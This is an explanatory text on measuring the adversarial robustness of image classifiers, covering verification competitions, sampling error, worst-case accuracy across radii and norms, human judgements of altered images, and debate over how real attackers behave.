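Before this test, a false proof could easily go unnoticed. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported success on every image in a benchmark where no other entrant could find an adversarial example, and the organisers discovered only later that the result was unsound. The competition has since adopted planted examples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that a "verified" answer on any of them probably means a bug.

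Rounding is a subtler problem because many verifiers are built for exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds every intermediate result, and different software or hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. If the correct logit leads by less than the rounding error, a network that is safe under exact arithmetic can give the wrong answer when it runs.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers tightened their rules for such cases. Earlier contests accepted adversarial examples that exceeded the limits by a small tolerance, so one verifier could correctly prove an image safe while another received credit for an adversarial example just outside the ball. The altered input must now obey the limit exactly. If the outputs miss the required result by no more than 0.0001, the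 entrant still gets the points, but the example doesn't count against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on the closest cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one, so a verifier needs 15 correct answers for each wrong one to break even. This penalty discourages careless claims, but the organisers usually don't know the correct answer unless someone finds an adversarial example.

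### Error from the choice of test images

Even a perfect verifier would give the true worst-case accuracy only for the images tested. The 10,000 MNIST test images are a sample of all the digits people might write, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy of 88%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88\times 0.12}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.00325$$

or about a third of a percentage point. Under the same attack, accuracy on new digits from the same source would probably lie between 87.4% and 88.6%. More test images would narrow this range, but they wouldn't reveal adversarial examples that the attack misses.

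The ten lowest scores on the MNIST board all fall within that range, but their order on the test set is exact because all the attacks were run on the same images. Whether the order would hold on new images depends on how much the attacks' successes overlap. The leader succeeded on four more images than the runner-up. If it succeeded on 12 images where the runner-up failed, and failed on 8 where the runner-up succeeded, the standard error of the lead would be about $\sqrt{12+8}\approx 4.5$ images, so the lead could easily disappear on a new test set.

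Sampling error is larger for certified results because verifiers are slow and researchers often test them on few images. The BICCOS scores are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests samples of 200 images. For a sample of that size, a score of 76.5% has a standard error of three percentage points. The attack and the verifier agreed on every image in the MNIST sample, but this could happen with 200 images even if as many as 1.5% of the full test set were undecided.

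## What does worst-case accuracy at one radius leave out?

Even if a verifier settled every test image and gave us a network's exact worst-case accuracy, the figure would apply to only one radius and one norm. It would count some errors that people make too, and it might have little to do with what real attackers try.

### One point on a curve

Each test image has a distance, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the network wrong, or 0 if it is wrong already. The true worst-case accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of images whose distance is larger than $\varepsilon$, so it traces a curve that falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. A leaderboard fixes $\varepsilon$ and reports one point on this curve. Here are invented distances for two networks and five images.

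| | Network P | Network Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Image 2 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Image 3 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Image 4 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Image 5 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| **Accuracy at 0.2** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Accuracy at 0.3** | **80%** | **60%** |
| **Accuracy at 0.35** | **0%** | **60%** |

P's worst-case accuracy is 20 points higher than Q's at a radius of 0.3 and 60 points lower at 0.35. The average distance, which equals the area under the curve, is 0.27 for P and 0.31 for Q, so Q is more robust by that measure.

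P behaves much like the MNIST challenge network. Mądry and colleagues trained that network at a radius of 0.3 and saw its accuracy under PGD drop sharply just beyond that radius. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacks left the network with 88% accuracy at 0.3 but only about 50% at 0.34, the median distance to an adversarial example.

The other classifier in that comparison, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white. It has learned a separate model of how each digit looks, and it picks the digit whose model fits the image best. It kept 77% accuracy at a radius of 0.3, 11 points below the challenge network, but its median distance was 0.44. The same paper notes that a radius of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS.

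### Robustness in one norm guarantees little in another

A change with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.3 can't move any pixel by more than 0.3. An image that is safe at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 is therefore also safe at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.3, but not necessarily at a larger one. Turning two black pixels white has an $\ell_2$ size of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) and lies far outside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much, so this $\ell_\infty$ guarantee doesn't cover even one pixel turning from black to white.

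The next table gives the accuracy that remains under the combination of all attacks in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, with the median distance in brackets. ABS is Binary ABS without the rounding.

| Network | $\ell_\infty$, radius 0.3 | $\ell_2$, radius 1.5 | $\ell_0$, 12 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
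| Challenge network | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
| Binary ABS | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

Each norm puts a different network first. The two ABS scores may be too high, because these classifiers run an optimisation on every image, which makes gradients hard to compute and would keep them off RobustBench. The challenge network's 0% can't be an overestimate, since accuracy can't go any lower. The attack that produced it adds black and white specks until the network makes a mistake, then restores pixels one at a time for as long as the mistake remains. For half the images, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to fool the challenge network, compared with nine for the ordinary network, so the challenge network is more fragile by this measure.

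Mądry and colleagues had thought the network also resisted $\ell_2$ attacks, keeping good accuracy even at a radius of 4.5. But they had tested it with PGD, which probably missed adversarial examples because of the network's pixel thresholds.

### Nine types of attack at once

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. Three types limit the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change to the image. The others shift colours, move pixels slightly, warp the image elastically, alter its JPEG-compressed form (two of the nine types), or limit a measure of how different the image looks.

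Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each network $h$ with a specialist. For an attack $P$, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

where $\text{acc}^*(P)$ is the accuracy of a small network trained against that attack alone. A score of 50 means that the network gets half as many images right as the specialist does.

The best network, which its developers had trained against all three norms with extra data, scored an average of 67.76 over all the attacks. When Dai and colleagues took each network's lowest score over the 180 attacks, the best was 3.30. Scores are relative to a specialist's accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, so the network with that score got at most 3.3% of images right under its worst attack. Random guessing would get about 10%. Empirical worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network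 classifies it correctly under every attack, so it can't be higher than that 3.3%.

The worst-case score is harsh because it compares a single network with 180 specialists, and perhaps no network could match them all. It also depends on which attacks and strengths the organisers include. The three networks with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on average, and had the lowest accuracy of all 16 on unaltered images.

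Attacks that move or warp pixels were the hardest to resist. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had the best average score against elastic warping, 38.48, and ranked seventh overall. In a separate experiment, longer training raised a network's average score but lowered its worst-case score, because the network got worse at resisting elastic warping while improving against everything else. Larger networks usually do better on a single-norm leaderboard, but they often did worse here.

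*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a framework for automated testing, also reports a gap between average and worst-case robustness, of 23.5 percentage points for leading RobustBench networks. This figure isn't comparable with the gap in *MultiRobustBench*, which uses ratios to specialists and a different set of attacks. Talluri also describes a 2025 method from Dai's group that keeps training a network as new types of attack appear and is designed to preserve its resistance to the old ones. The group tested the method on more than 100 combinations of attacks, but it gives no guarantee against types of attack that the network hasn't been trained on.

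### Images that people misread too

A perfect score may also be the wrong target. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that ranks first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard by best known accuracy. AutoAttack defeated it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and they asked whether people could still label those altered images correctly.

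Three members of the team tried the 2,629 images and got about 64% right on average. If people would also get the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 got 44% of the same 2,629 images right.

The team then counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 counted as invalid. In 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed nothing clear. Fort's two examples of people agreeing with the network were therefore not isolated cases.

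An invalid image counts against a network that classifies it as a person would. If the raters' judgements are right, at least 7.27% of the test images can be changed within the 8/255 radius so that they no longer show the labelled object, so a classifier with human-like vision couldn't score above 92.73%. A network might still reach 100% if no permitted image lies within the radius of two test images with different labels, but it would have to give the original label, such as "horse", to some pictures in which people see something else.

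The 90% estimate for people is rough because it relies on only three raters from one team and an unchecked assumption about the other 7,371 images. The raters also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. But AutoAttack's changes were designed to fool a network, and Bartoldson and colleagues point out that people's accuracy could well be lower on changes designed to fool people.

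They found a similar limit with a different method. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted a formula to the results, and extrapolated it. In the extrapolation, robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$. The agreement with the human estimate is suggestive, but extrapolating compute by a factor of nearly a billion could easily give an answer that is wrong by several percentage points.

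Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Human limits therefore explain only part of the network's errors, and people are still about 17 points ahead. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend leaving out invalid images when scoring networks. But AutoAttack produces different images for each network, so raters would have to check a new set for every network submitted.

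Human limits probably matter less for the MNIST challenge. According to *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, the smallest changes that fool the challenge network are clearly visible but make little sense to people as digits.

### Do real attackers make small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that the standard test is a poor model of security. They looked for real systems that someone might attack and asked what inputs each attacker could submit.

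| What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Any change that keeps the content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter, to viewers who don't mind some cropping |
| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and the guards |
| Anything that carries a payload | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
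| Only changes that nobody can notice | No convincing example found |

Papers on defences often mention an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also argue that a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes many pixel values a lot. Many attackers can also choose their starting point, whereas worst-case accuracy is an average over test images that the attacker didn't pick. A spammer, for example, needs only one message that gets through.

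Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) add evidence from industry in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company gave them data on roughly 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, and the few others that the researchers examined used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their own expertise and needed 320 and 608 queries.

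This is good evidence that simple methods often suffice, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The sample consisted of 9,000 pages for which the detector gave uncertain results. A strong gradient-based attack could make the detector misclassify a page with high confidence, and that page wouldn't be in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their slides, where they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

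The dispute extends to intrusion and malware detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers can't see the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector and can more easily make changes without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients on the assumption that an attacker without them would run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best. On that assumption, a gradient-based test estimates what an attacker could find through many random trials. For example, Square Attack, which uses random search, nearly matched the best gradient-based attacks on the MNIST network.

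The main argument for the standard test is that it is a necessary first step. Mądry and colleagues call robustness to a precisely defined class of attacks a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant networks, and say that better measures of visual similarity should follow. This argument holds when the real attacker can make any change within the ball, because additional options can only lower the worst-case accuracy. For example, someone who can upload any picture can get wrong answers from RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 network on at least 26% of the test images without leaving the ball. The argument doesn't apply to an attacker with a can of spray paint, who can't set each pixel of a camera image.

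Exact rules also make it possible to check entries by script and to prove images safe. Gilmer and colleagues criticize only work that claims to improve security, so their criticism doesn't apply to using the challenges to measure how well attacks search.

But passing a necessary test isn't always progress towards the real goal. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a stop-sign detector should give up accuracy on ordinary signs to resist tiny changes. A stronger reason for caution is that the challenge network did worse than a network with no defence when a few pixels changed completely.

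*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which no norm limited the attacks. Attackers could submit any picture that human judges unanimously called a bird or a bicycle, and a single confident mistake would break a defence. A defence could decline to answer on at most 20% of a set of ordinary pictures. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. Brown and colleagues planned to start with a warm-up of three fixed attacks, to make sure that some defence could withstand those. They expected many defences to overfit to the three attacks, and intended the open contest to expose them.
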